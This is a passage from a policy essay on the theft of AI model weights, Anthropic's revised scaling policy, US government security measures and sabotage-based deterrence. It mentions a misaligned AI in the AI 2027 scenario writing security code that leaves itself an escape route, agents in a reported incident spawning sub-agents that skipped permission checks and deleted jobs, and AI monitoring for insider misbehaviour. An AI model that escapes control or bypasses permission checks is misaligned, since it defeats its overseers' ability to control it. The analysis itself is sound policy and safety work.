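Another difficulty is that OpenBrain needs AI labour to protect its AI. The company takes about 12 months to raise its weight security from level 3 to level 5, compared with the two to three years that Nevo proposed for a national sprint. The commenter who raised distillation found the faster schedule vaguely plausible, given how much of the work AI does. If the AI labour arrives later than expected, the better security will too. The models most worth stealing would presumably also arrive later, so the delay might do little harm. But China would still have Agent-2, which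 is almost as good as the best human hackers, to help it look for weaknesses.

In the scenario, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because no human is as good at it, but Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned. Dean estimates that by December 2027 in the race ending, OpenBrain's best model has a 30 percent chance of being able to copy itself out of the data centre, even with weights security at level 5. He expects AI to write most of the security code by then, and it could leave itself a way out. A company that relies on untrustworthy AI to reach level 5 quickly may therefore reduce the risk from China while increasing the risk from its own model.

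*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* objects on political grounds that Chinese AI is always misaligned in the scenario and only American AI might be aligned, so caring about safety and wanting America to win are the same. This is accurate about the slowdown ending, where DeepCent adopts a hasty fix because it can't risk falling further behind. But in the race ending, America is winning and its AI still kills everyone. The scenario therefore gives little support to the idea that an American lead is enough.

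### The forecast for 2026 and what happened

Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, which has graded the scenario twice. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts objected that this made the forecast look more accurate than it was, because AI's speed-up of research was only 17 percent of the predicted amount. The 65 percent figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace.

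The parts of the forecast that bear on theft have a mixed record.

| Forecast for late 2025 and 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | 0 to 2 months, as of February 2026 |
| China is about 6 months behind | 4 to 6 months |
| China has about 12 percent of AI computing power | Still a reasonable estimate, though the data are poor |
| China starts to merge its AI companies in mid-2026 | No sign of it by then |
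| The leader reaches SL3 by mid-2026 | Not reached, in the authors' own judgement, though protection of weights alone may be better |

"AI 2027" was nearly right about the gap between Chinese and US AI, but it wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would take AI much more seriously by now. This matters because the theft in the scenario is part of a national push on AI. A less interested government might not use its one good chance at theft to steal a model.

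AI 2027 was also wrong about competition inside the United States. In the scenario, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent after the theft, and the committee struggles to justify a pause. The real leader is at most about two months ahead of its American competitors, even without a theft. A company that paused for safety today would probably fall behind another American company before a Chinese one caught up. Theft therefore worsens a problem that a company's own plan already has. It matters more for a national plan, in which the government could make all the American companies slow down together.

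According to the update, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve an SL3 rating because neither was secure against today's AI agents. Even a full SL3 rating would not be reassuring, because OpenBrain is at that level in the scenario when Agent-2 is stolen.

There may still be some time to improve security. The scenario's authors have said that when they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. FutureSearch (2026), which makes its own forecasts, reports that several of them moved their dates for a superhuman coder later during 2025, and two moved them earlier again in early 2026. If progress continues at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the update projects AI that can replace a company's programmers by mid-2027. Such a model would be worth a major operation to steal, and OpenAI and Anthropic will probably be guarding their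 best models at around SL3 at the start of that year.

The AI Futures Project has since moved from forecasting to advice. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the "linchpin" of this plan. Such an agreement depends less on either country staying ahead, but theft could still undermine it, because a government with a stolen model could more easily break the agreement in secret.

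## Anthropic's lead strategy and its security commitments, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic argues for a democratic lead and also builds some of the models that a rival would most want to steal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued since 2024 that democracies must get ahead in AI and then share the benefits. Until February 2026, the company had a safety policy that was generally understood as a commitment to stop before building certain very capable models if it couldn't protect them from states. It then dropped that commitment, but its policy proposals still aim to keep democracies ahead.

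### A lead built on chips

Amodei set out the strategy in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting lead, possibly a temporary one, to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries preferred accepting the offer to competing. Amodei doesn't list protecting the models from theft, unless securing the supply chain includes it.

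In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip restrictions would largely determine whether only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models in 2026 or 2027. He accepted DeepSeek's account of how it had trained its models and took no position on whether it had distilled Western models. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that withholding chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully.

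These essays base the lead mainly on chips and give theft little space. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* covers leaks in more detail, but the ones it calls on Washington to stop are chip smuggling, the use of rented chips abroad and distillation, and stopping all three wouldn't prevent a spy from copying the weights.

There is a good argument for concentrating on chips, since they are the part of a lead that survives a theft. But chips alone don't preserve a buffer of several years. In the earlier example, one theft cut the time a leader could stop development from four years to one, even though the rival was short of chips.

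### The policy of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as "if-then" commitments: if a model reached a certain level of ability, it would require stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), which is a different scale from RAND's security levels. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The higher levels might be too difficult for one company to reach alone, but Anthropic hoped governments would be helping by then.

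The commitments had force because Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. But the policy was unfinished, and Holden Karnofsky, who later led its rewriting, says it contained little detail about ASL-4 and ASL-5. The promise to stop state theft was therefore partly an inference. People generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.

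Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 to specify the results its security should achieve instead of particular controls. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it also dropped a commitment to protect models at ASL-2 from distillation, because those models weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. American agencies date China's distillation campaigns from at least late 2024. Anthropic's reasoning was sound if the only concern was misuse of the copied abilities, but a rival can also use harmless abilities to catch up.

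Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) includes the controls the company was then planning for ASL-3. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, with a colleague's approval, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. The company also planned regular sweeps for hidden listening devices, a measure that RAND reserves for ISL4, its level for protecting insights from leading states.

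### Whom ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The security standard is meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies from stealing model weights, but not state programmes that target the company with new methods of attack.

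On 14 May Anthropic also widened the standard's exclusions from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The standard now excludes an employee whom a foreign government blackmails into copying files, even if the attempt is clumsy.

Anthropic justified this by the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. Weapons were a concern mainly if many people got access to a model without safeguards, and a reliable way around the safeguards was more likely to cause that than theft. Few employees would be able to steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For automated research, the concern was that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

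This is reasonable for preventing misuse, but it doesn't protect a lead. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to address misuse by many people, whereas Amodei's strategy depends on what a single government might do with the model. One compromised employee can be enough for a state to copy a model, and one copy can remove most of the lead. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 with an insider's help. Google took 19 months to catch Linwei Ding, whom the judge considered disorganized.

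Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. According to Karnofsky, some thought it should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. He considers the stricter standard unrealistic in the time the company had, and thinks the company probably meets the looser one even without its limits on outgoing data, one of its main security projects. The May amendment adopted the looser standard.

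### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans for further improvement are mostly public goals, and it promises to report openly on its progress. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards.

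Anthropic now includes protection from states among its recommendations for the industry. In the current version, it recommends that a developer whose AI can automate AI research should be able to argue that theft of the weights wouldn't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backed the thief. Anthropic expects this to require "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plans for the same stage include ambitious security research and close monitoring of its AI development, but they don't specify a security level.

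Even the recommended security level is lower than the lead strategy needs, because a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for the top-priority operations that only SL5 is meant to stop.

The recommendation also doesn't count a state as a threat to the weights if that state is bound by a credible safety regime. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since a thief who follows the owner's safety rules may be no more dangerous than the owner. But if China joined such a regime and then stole the leading model, the democracies would still lose their lead.

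When Anthropic explained the change, it cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible to illustrate how difficult the higher levels might be. This doesn't explain why Anthropic can't commit to SL4, which it recommends. SL4 would be slow and expensive to reach, and a company at SL4 has to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. The case for dropping the commitment therefore depends on whether Anthropic should accept these burdens while its competitors don't.

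### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky argues that it shouldn't. He started pushing for the change in February 2025 and accepts significant responsibility for it. He also has a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, since he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the abilities associated with ASL-4 and above within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way, in that time, to secure the company against states or to make its safeguards withstand their attempts at misuse. He thought the company would have to pause development, perhaps for years, or prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Nevo's sprint of two to three years and the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 support his view of the timing.

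Karnofsky also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. Some competitors aren't far behind and would treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic would also struggle to convince anyone that the pause was necessary, because a company can lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can prove they are dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a large trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk in question was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused at this stage would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

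Competition between American companies strengthens his argument. If SL4 halved the speed of Anthropic's research for a year, the company would lose six months of progress. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart in February, so Anthropic would finish the year at least four months behind. If every American company adopted SL4 together, none would fall behind the others, but the country would lose six months relative to China.

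With a lead as short as today's, the slowdown from strict security may shorten the lead more than a theft would. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries are moving at the same speed. If China steals a model two months behind the best and takes a month to get it running, the lead falls to three months. If the United States instead spends a year at half speed, it loses the whole lead. With a 12-month lead, the same theft would shorten the lead by nine months, and the slowdown would shorten it by only six. Theft also does more harm if the stolen model speeds up China's research, or if China could use it as a weapon. But judged only by its effect on the lead, strict security is hardest to justify when the lead is short, and by the time the lead is long, it may be too late to start building that security.

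### Pressure on the company's own judgement

Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy discouraged honest assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were below the thresholds, or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

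These decisions showed signs of becoming difficult. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but that reaching it was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

A company that loses less by admitting its model is dangerous has less reason to deny it, and Anthropic's Risk Reports have contained some embarrassing admissions. But Anthropic can now admit that its security falls short of its own recommendation and continue anyway. When risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies on the argument that others would be doing the same, it has to publish that reasoning and get its board's approval, but it does not have to stop.

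Karnofsky also doubts that protecting weights was the best use of the company's effort. ASL-3 led it to concentrate on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and perhaps to neglect many small, dull improvements. The incidents of 2026 give his view some support, since outsiders got in through suppliers and a badly configured publishing system. But fixing those weaknesses wouldn't be enough to stop a state from stealing the weights.

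### A promise that applies only to a leader

An appendix to the policy still contains two commitments to delay for safety, both covering models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Under the first, if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. The second applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. Those recommendations include roughly SL4 security, so Anthropic would have to bring its own security close to that level before continuing.

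This is the lead strategy applied to a single company, which gets ahead and then uses the time to work on safety. It is also the closest remaining equivalent to the old security commitment. But its conditions are hard to meet because the leading American companies have been only weeks apart. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models that its competitors keep private.

This commitment lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic learned that China had stolen its best model, it could hardly believe it still had one, and it would be free to resume development without finishing the safety work. If the theft went undetected, Anthropic would keep its promise and spend months improving its security while China was already using the model.

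Meeting the SL4 requirement could by itself take as long as the lead lasts. If Thiergart's 2025 estimate was right, the leading companies gained less than one RAND level in the following 18 months. A leader that started at SL3 and improved at that pace would need more than 18 months to reach SL4, and few forecasters expect any company to have a lead that long.

Anthropic has said since April that it remains free to pause at any time, not only in these two cases, and that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer.

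### The roadmap's dates

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) and an archive, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), show how the company's plans for stronger security have changed.

| Date | What Anthropic planned or reported |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | It will start one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April |
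| 2 April 2026 | It has chosen a small trial of research under extreme security, with the first phase due on 15 May, and a way to check which model produced an output |
| 5 May 2026 | It moves the first phase to 30 September and doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years |
| 19 October 2026 | It has a prototype of the secure research environment, but concentrated on productivity costs and not on physical security |
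| Early 2027 | The earliest date at which it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| 1 July 2027 | It aims to have made most of a long list of general security improvements |

The general hardening is therefore due as much as six months after Anthropic's models might be able to automate AI research, and six months is about the whole American lead over China. The hardening may still come first, because early 2027 is only the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible for that automation. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time research is automated, but its examples don't include the hardening. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the hardening, once finished, will stop a state from stealing model weights.

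Anthropic delayed the secure research trial in May so that the same people could work on hardening, which it thought would do more for safety. This was a sensible choice after the lapses that spring. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks are a bigger problem, because the draft SL5 standard places all sensitive work on such a network. Anthropic's deputy head of security helped to write the draft, and the SL5 Task Force published it in the same month that Anthropic recorded its doubts.

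By October Anthropic was more positive. It had run work in prototype environments to measure how much strict security would slow its staff, and had started using some of the necessary controls. It plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon. This plan fits RAND's finding that an SL5 data centre is already feasible for running models but not yet for developing them.

Anthropic prioritised other work over physical security, although buildings are among the things that take longest to prepare. But in October it added data-centre security to the improvements due by July 2027, because it is building more of its own sites.

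The other security project checks that an output comes from a particular set of weights. This would help detect an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it isn't aimed at theft. In February, Anthropic had also considered piloting continuous staff vetting and a system in which researchers never handle the weights directly, and adding protection for its most valuable algorithmic insights. Each would have done more to protect a lead, though Anthropic may be pursuing some of them outside the roadmap.

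Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, which would do more than its other goals to guard against dishonest employees. It wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. If this works, it would partly protect against the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes.

### The Risk Report of August 2026

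Anthropic's monitoring still had large gaps in the summer, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In one incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged set an agent to work on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out from the missing jobs rather than from its monitoring, and someone who only copied files would have left less to notice.

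The report also explains why Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect. Attackers have more places to target as Anthropic adds computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can strengthen their defences.

As Anthropic checks customers more carefully and blocks distillation, its models become harder to copy legally or by deception, which gives rivals a further reason to steal the weights. This complicates the strategy in *2028*, which relies partly on ending distillation. If that succeeds, Chinese developers will lose a cheap way to keep up, and the Chinese government will have more reason to order a theft. Anthropic recognises this incentive in its security analysis, but *2028* treats the end of distillation as a gain for the American lead.

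The review lists ten controls on access to the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic has removed its caveats on six of them from the public version, without saying which six. That may keep useful information from thieves, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell how well most of the controls work. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an outside review but hadn't.

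Anthropic now has more worth stealing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs that its models' ability to do automated research was improving faster. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz puts Model 2 only about a month ahead on a broader measure of ability, but a thief interested in automated research would care more about the first result. The thief also couldn't distil Model 2, because Anthropic uses it only internally.

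### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. They told him to hold the company to it. He adds that Karnofsky had been more careful when the two of them spoke.

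Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and that he expected from the start that a first version would change a great deal. He and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue if less careful competitors were pressing ahead. Karnofsky says he never expected companies to pause voluntarily for long, and mainly hoped that their policies would lead to regulation. He grants that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment.

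A company that used METR's exception was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never had to make that announcement because it changed its policy, with version 3.0, before it reached the higher thresholds. Karnofsky thinks an announcement would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other companies that they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy early and explain why.

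The critics are right that a commitment to pause is worth little if the company can rewrite it when it would have to pause. But Anthropic could also rewrite the old policy, so a government or investor who relied on it to keep the company's weights from China was mistaken even before February. Version 3.0 makes the company's position clearer, but it doesn't make the weights any safer, and it removes one reason for the company to secure them quickly.

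Other critics object that Anthropic treats politics as outside its control. They argue that if competition prevents the company from protecting its models, it should say so as loudly as possible and call for a pause that covers everyone. Karnofsky agrees that safety can't be left to the companies, and thinks version 3.0 helps make this clear to regulators.

### The strategy after February

Anthropic changed its security commitment without changing its lead strategy to match. In the February roadmap, it promised policy proposals that would manage risk without slowing democracies relative to autocracies, and the October version still contains that aim. *2028*, published the same year, sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months. But by then Anthropic had concluded that it couldn't promise to protect its best models from the government it wants to stay ahead of.

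The two positions are compatible if chips alone can provide a large enough lead. Anthropic could argue that China will steal some models but won't have the computing power to make full use of them, and that export controls therefore matter more than secrecy. But Anthropic would then have to aim for a smaller lead and make the rest of its plan work with it. In the earlier example, a theft left the leader three months ahead whether it had started with 12 months or 24. Theft would also weaken the offer to share AI's benefits, because China would already have some of what the coalition was offering.

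The strategy could also include asking the government for the help that SL5 would probably need. Karnofsky's objection to strict security is much weaker if the government requires every American company to adopt it. No company would then fall behind a less careful American competitor, although the country would still lose time to China.

The closest thing to a revision so far is a policy goal that Anthropic added in October because automated research could outpace governments and safety measures. Anthropic intends to publish proposals for controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has decided not to. A slower pace would give companies more time to improve their security. But if the limits applied only in democracies, they would also reduce the lead, and Anthropic would have to decide how much of it to give up.

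## The United States government's race strategy and the deterrence alternative

Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead in AI but no longer promises to protect its best models from theft by states. The American government, which also wants to stay ahead, could help protect them. An executive order of January 2025 called for continued American dominance in AI, and since then the government has offered companies help with security while requiring little of them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a competing proposal, treats seeking dominance as dangerous in itself. It predicts that rivals will sabotage any country's bid for a decisive lead, and it proposes that governments build a stable balance around the threat of sabotage.

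### Dominance as the goal

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House describes a race that the United States and its allies must win. It wants America to have the most powerful AI systems and the largest AI "ecosystem", roughly the companies, products and users that rely on American technology, because it expects whoever has the largest ecosystem to set global standards. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want to use a lead for safety work or bargaining, but the White House's goal is to stay ahead indefinitely, so the lead would need indefinite protection.

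The plan's introduction lists preventing the theft of advanced technology among its principles, but the recommendation on protecting AI companies is one sentence long. It calls for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with the government's AI testing centre CAISI, to work with leading developers to help them guard against hackers, insiders and other threats. It has no deadline, budget or required level of security.

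The White House asks much more of data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies. They must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed this but thought DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, urgently needed to fund new work on securing hardware and supply chains.

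Even if the government builds such data centres, the companies will still train the models and keep copies at their own sites, which are secured to about SL3. A thief needs only one copy and would presumably go to the less protected site.

### Few obligations for companies

Later measures cover security in more detail, but most of them leave companies free to decline.

| Measure | What it provides | What it requires of AI companies |
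|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cooperation against hackers and insiders, standards for secure government data centres | Nothing |
| Defence act, December 2025 | Security standards for AI the Pentagon buys, guidance against theft by states | Pentagon suppliers must meet the standards once they exist |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | A policy against theft of intellectual property, early government access to some models | Nothing, since access is voluntary |
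| Memorandum NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Partnerships on staff vetting, threat intelligence and distillation | Nothing, since only "willing" companies take part |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | A "morally binding" promise from six companies |

The strongest legal requirement is in section 1513 of the defence act. It orders the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for AI and to write them into its contracts, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the standards will cover staff risks, tampering, and theft of systems and data. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) adds that they will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon.

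Security standards for Pentagon suppliers could partly answer Karnofsky's objection that a company that tightens its security alone will fall behind, because every supplier would face the same rules. But the standards are meant to reduce risks to the Pentagon, so they might not cover a company's best internal model. A company could also avoid them by giving up Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon may be reluctant to enforce rules that delay new models. Its AI strategy, which Kraus quotes, says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

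Section 6601 of the act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, but companies don't have to follow it. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, would count the theft of model weights from a Pentagon AI supplier as a "covered incident". If suppliers had to report such incidents, the government would learn about thefts that companies now have reasons to keep quiet.

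The most practical offer of help came in June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help to vet staff, run joint test attacks, improve the security of data centres and support security research that companies can't do alone. RAND and Nevo think companies need much of this help from the government. The partnerships also cover distillation, the subject of the three agencies' advisory in September. But the memorandum doesn't require companies to reach any particular level of security, and it lets the agencies decide how much help to offer.

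Three days earlier, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House had made it national policy to protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The order mostly concerns the defence of government systems and critical infrastructure, and none of the tasks it assigns is to secure the companies' weights. The order also lets developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. This lets more people use a sensitive model, though the order calls for safeguards against insiders. The order states that this scheme doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, so the government can't use it to make good security a condition of release.

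The September accord is voluntary too. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls Mascellino lists cover models with dangerous abilities and models that hack other systems, but not the theft of models. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump has also proposed an "AI Force", comparable to the Space Force, but has given few details of its mission or authority (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*).

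None of these measures itself funds the protection of the companies' models. The defence act authorises spending, but Congress must appropriate the money separately, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. The June order and memorandum also depend on available appropriations. The act authorises $150 million a year for two years to restrict American investment in sensitive technology in China and other countries of concern. By comparison, Nevo expects SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

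The administration has also weakened one of its protections against the effects of theft. Kraus describes its efforts to approve sales of powerful AI chips to China as an exception to a general policy of separating the two countries' technology. After a theft, the leader's remaining advantage is mostly its chips. In the earlier example, chip sales that raised the rival's speed from a quarter of the leader's to half would cut how long the leader could stop after a theft from 12 months to 6.

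### What the industry says it needs

Meserole, of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific policies. But he said companies need to know what security information they can share with each other under antitrust and export-control law, and when information they give the government might become public. He wants the government to strengthen its existing channels with companies instead of setting up new institutions.

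Clearer rules would help companies warn each other about attacks, but they wouldn't make strict security cheaper or stop a company that adopts it from falling behind one that doesn't. Meserole also argued that new AI abilities don't require new security practices. This is consistent with the breaches of 2026, which exploited ordinary weaknesses, but it applies less well to SL5, because much of the necessary equipment didn't exist when RAND described that level. The Forum has put more than $10 million into AI security research and evaluations, which is useful but far too little to develop that equipment.

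### A lead in adoption

Some of the same companies also argue for a kind of leadership that theft can hardly damage. In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on 24 July, more than 200 companies and organisations argue that the world will judge American leadership by how widely the country uses AI, in places such as factories, hospitals and farms, rather than by one frontier model. They therefore want the government to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions on them. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

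When anyone can download a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. The advantage then comes from businesses that have reorganised their work around AI, employees who know how to use it, and software built on American models, none of which a spy can copy quickly. The signatories also argue that closed models aren't automatically safe, because intruders can breach them, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

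A lead in adoption doesn't provide most of the benefits that lead-dependent plans rely on. China gets an open model on the same day as everyone else, so the release creates no extra time for safety work. The United States can't offer China access as part of a bargain or withhold it, because China already has the model. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them. The lead in adoption isn't secure either, because American companies have to compete for users with free Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days before the letter and planned to publish its weights.

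The signatories don't propose making every model open. OpenAI and Google still keep their best models closed, and the signatories assume that customers will keep using frontier models for the hardest problems. The approach therefore works best as partial insurance against theft. If a rival stole the leading closed model, the United States would keep the economic benefits of wide adoption but lose the time it wanted for safety.

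The letter also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asks the government to address unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts. This approach would allow action against false accounts, but not broad restrictions on training with another model's outputs. The White House is also sympathetic to open models. In its Action Plan, it argued that they have geostrategic value and left the decision to release them to developers.

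### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that countries are already in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

If one country tries to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the others, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project. They will be at its mercy if it succeeds, and they may die along with everyone else if it loses control of the system. An AI project is also easier to damage than to protect.

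A rival would start by spying on the project. Hackers or insiders might then secretly tamper with the training data or the weights, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected and they didn't know why. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has much less to gain from trying to dominate.

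The authors deny calling for attacks. They say that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, and that governments should turn this into a stable system of deterrence before a crisis. Under the other two parts of their strategy, governments would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors" and continue competing in economic and military uses of AI.

Under nuclear deterrence, a country can retaliate after it is attacked, but the threatened sabotage has to succeed before the other side finishes. Suppose a government needs two months to notice that a rival's AI has taken over its own research, and another to decide on an attack and carry it out. *AI 2027* imagines AI making OpenBrain's research 25 times faster in August 2027. At that pace, the rival would make more than six years of ordinary algorithmic progress in those three months.

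### Spies and security under deterrence

Deterrence depends on espionage, which undermines strategies that rely on a lead. A government has to know what its rivals are building and where the weak points are before it can decide whether and how to attack. An insider who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them. Spying may also reduce tension if each side can see that the other isn't trying for dominance.

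A country that can steal the leading model has less reason to destroy the project that built it, because theft gives it a way to keep up. But theft also makes deterrence harder to maintain. The thief doesn't need the huge training run that foreign intelligence agencies would be looking for, and it could improve the stolen model at a smaller site that is easier to hide.

Weight security therefore has a limited role in this strategy. Companies would have to keep their weights from terrorists and criminals, which on RAND's scale means something closer to SL3 than SL5. Protecting the weights against every state operation could be a problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes the race and considers deterrence a promising alternative, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously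 unstable. By this argument, Nevo's sprint to SL5 could make war more likely.

The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because protecting a file from theft is different from protecting a project from damage. A company could limit outgoing data so strictly that stealing the weights would take years, but saboteurs could still attack its data centre's electricity or cooling. Governments could agree to make theft very difficult while leaving the power supply exposed. However, it would be hard to persuade a company to accept that arrangement, and some SL5 measures, such as vetting staff and isolating networks, would obstruct saboteurs as well as thieves.

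### Whether deterrence still needs a lead

Deterrence doesn't require the United States, or any other country, to be ahead. A theft that narrows the gap between two countries could make the balance between them more stable, whereas it would wreck Aschenbrenner's plan.

Deterrence still depends on no country getting too far ahead. A leader with much better AI might block its rival's cyberattacks, find the spies, or finish its project before anyone could react. A rival whose hackers fell behind might also lose the ability to sabotage the leader. Unlike the other plans, which try to preserve a gap between countries, deterrence tries to keep the gap from becoming decisive. Governments would have to track the gap continuously, and such estimates can be wrong. American analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years.

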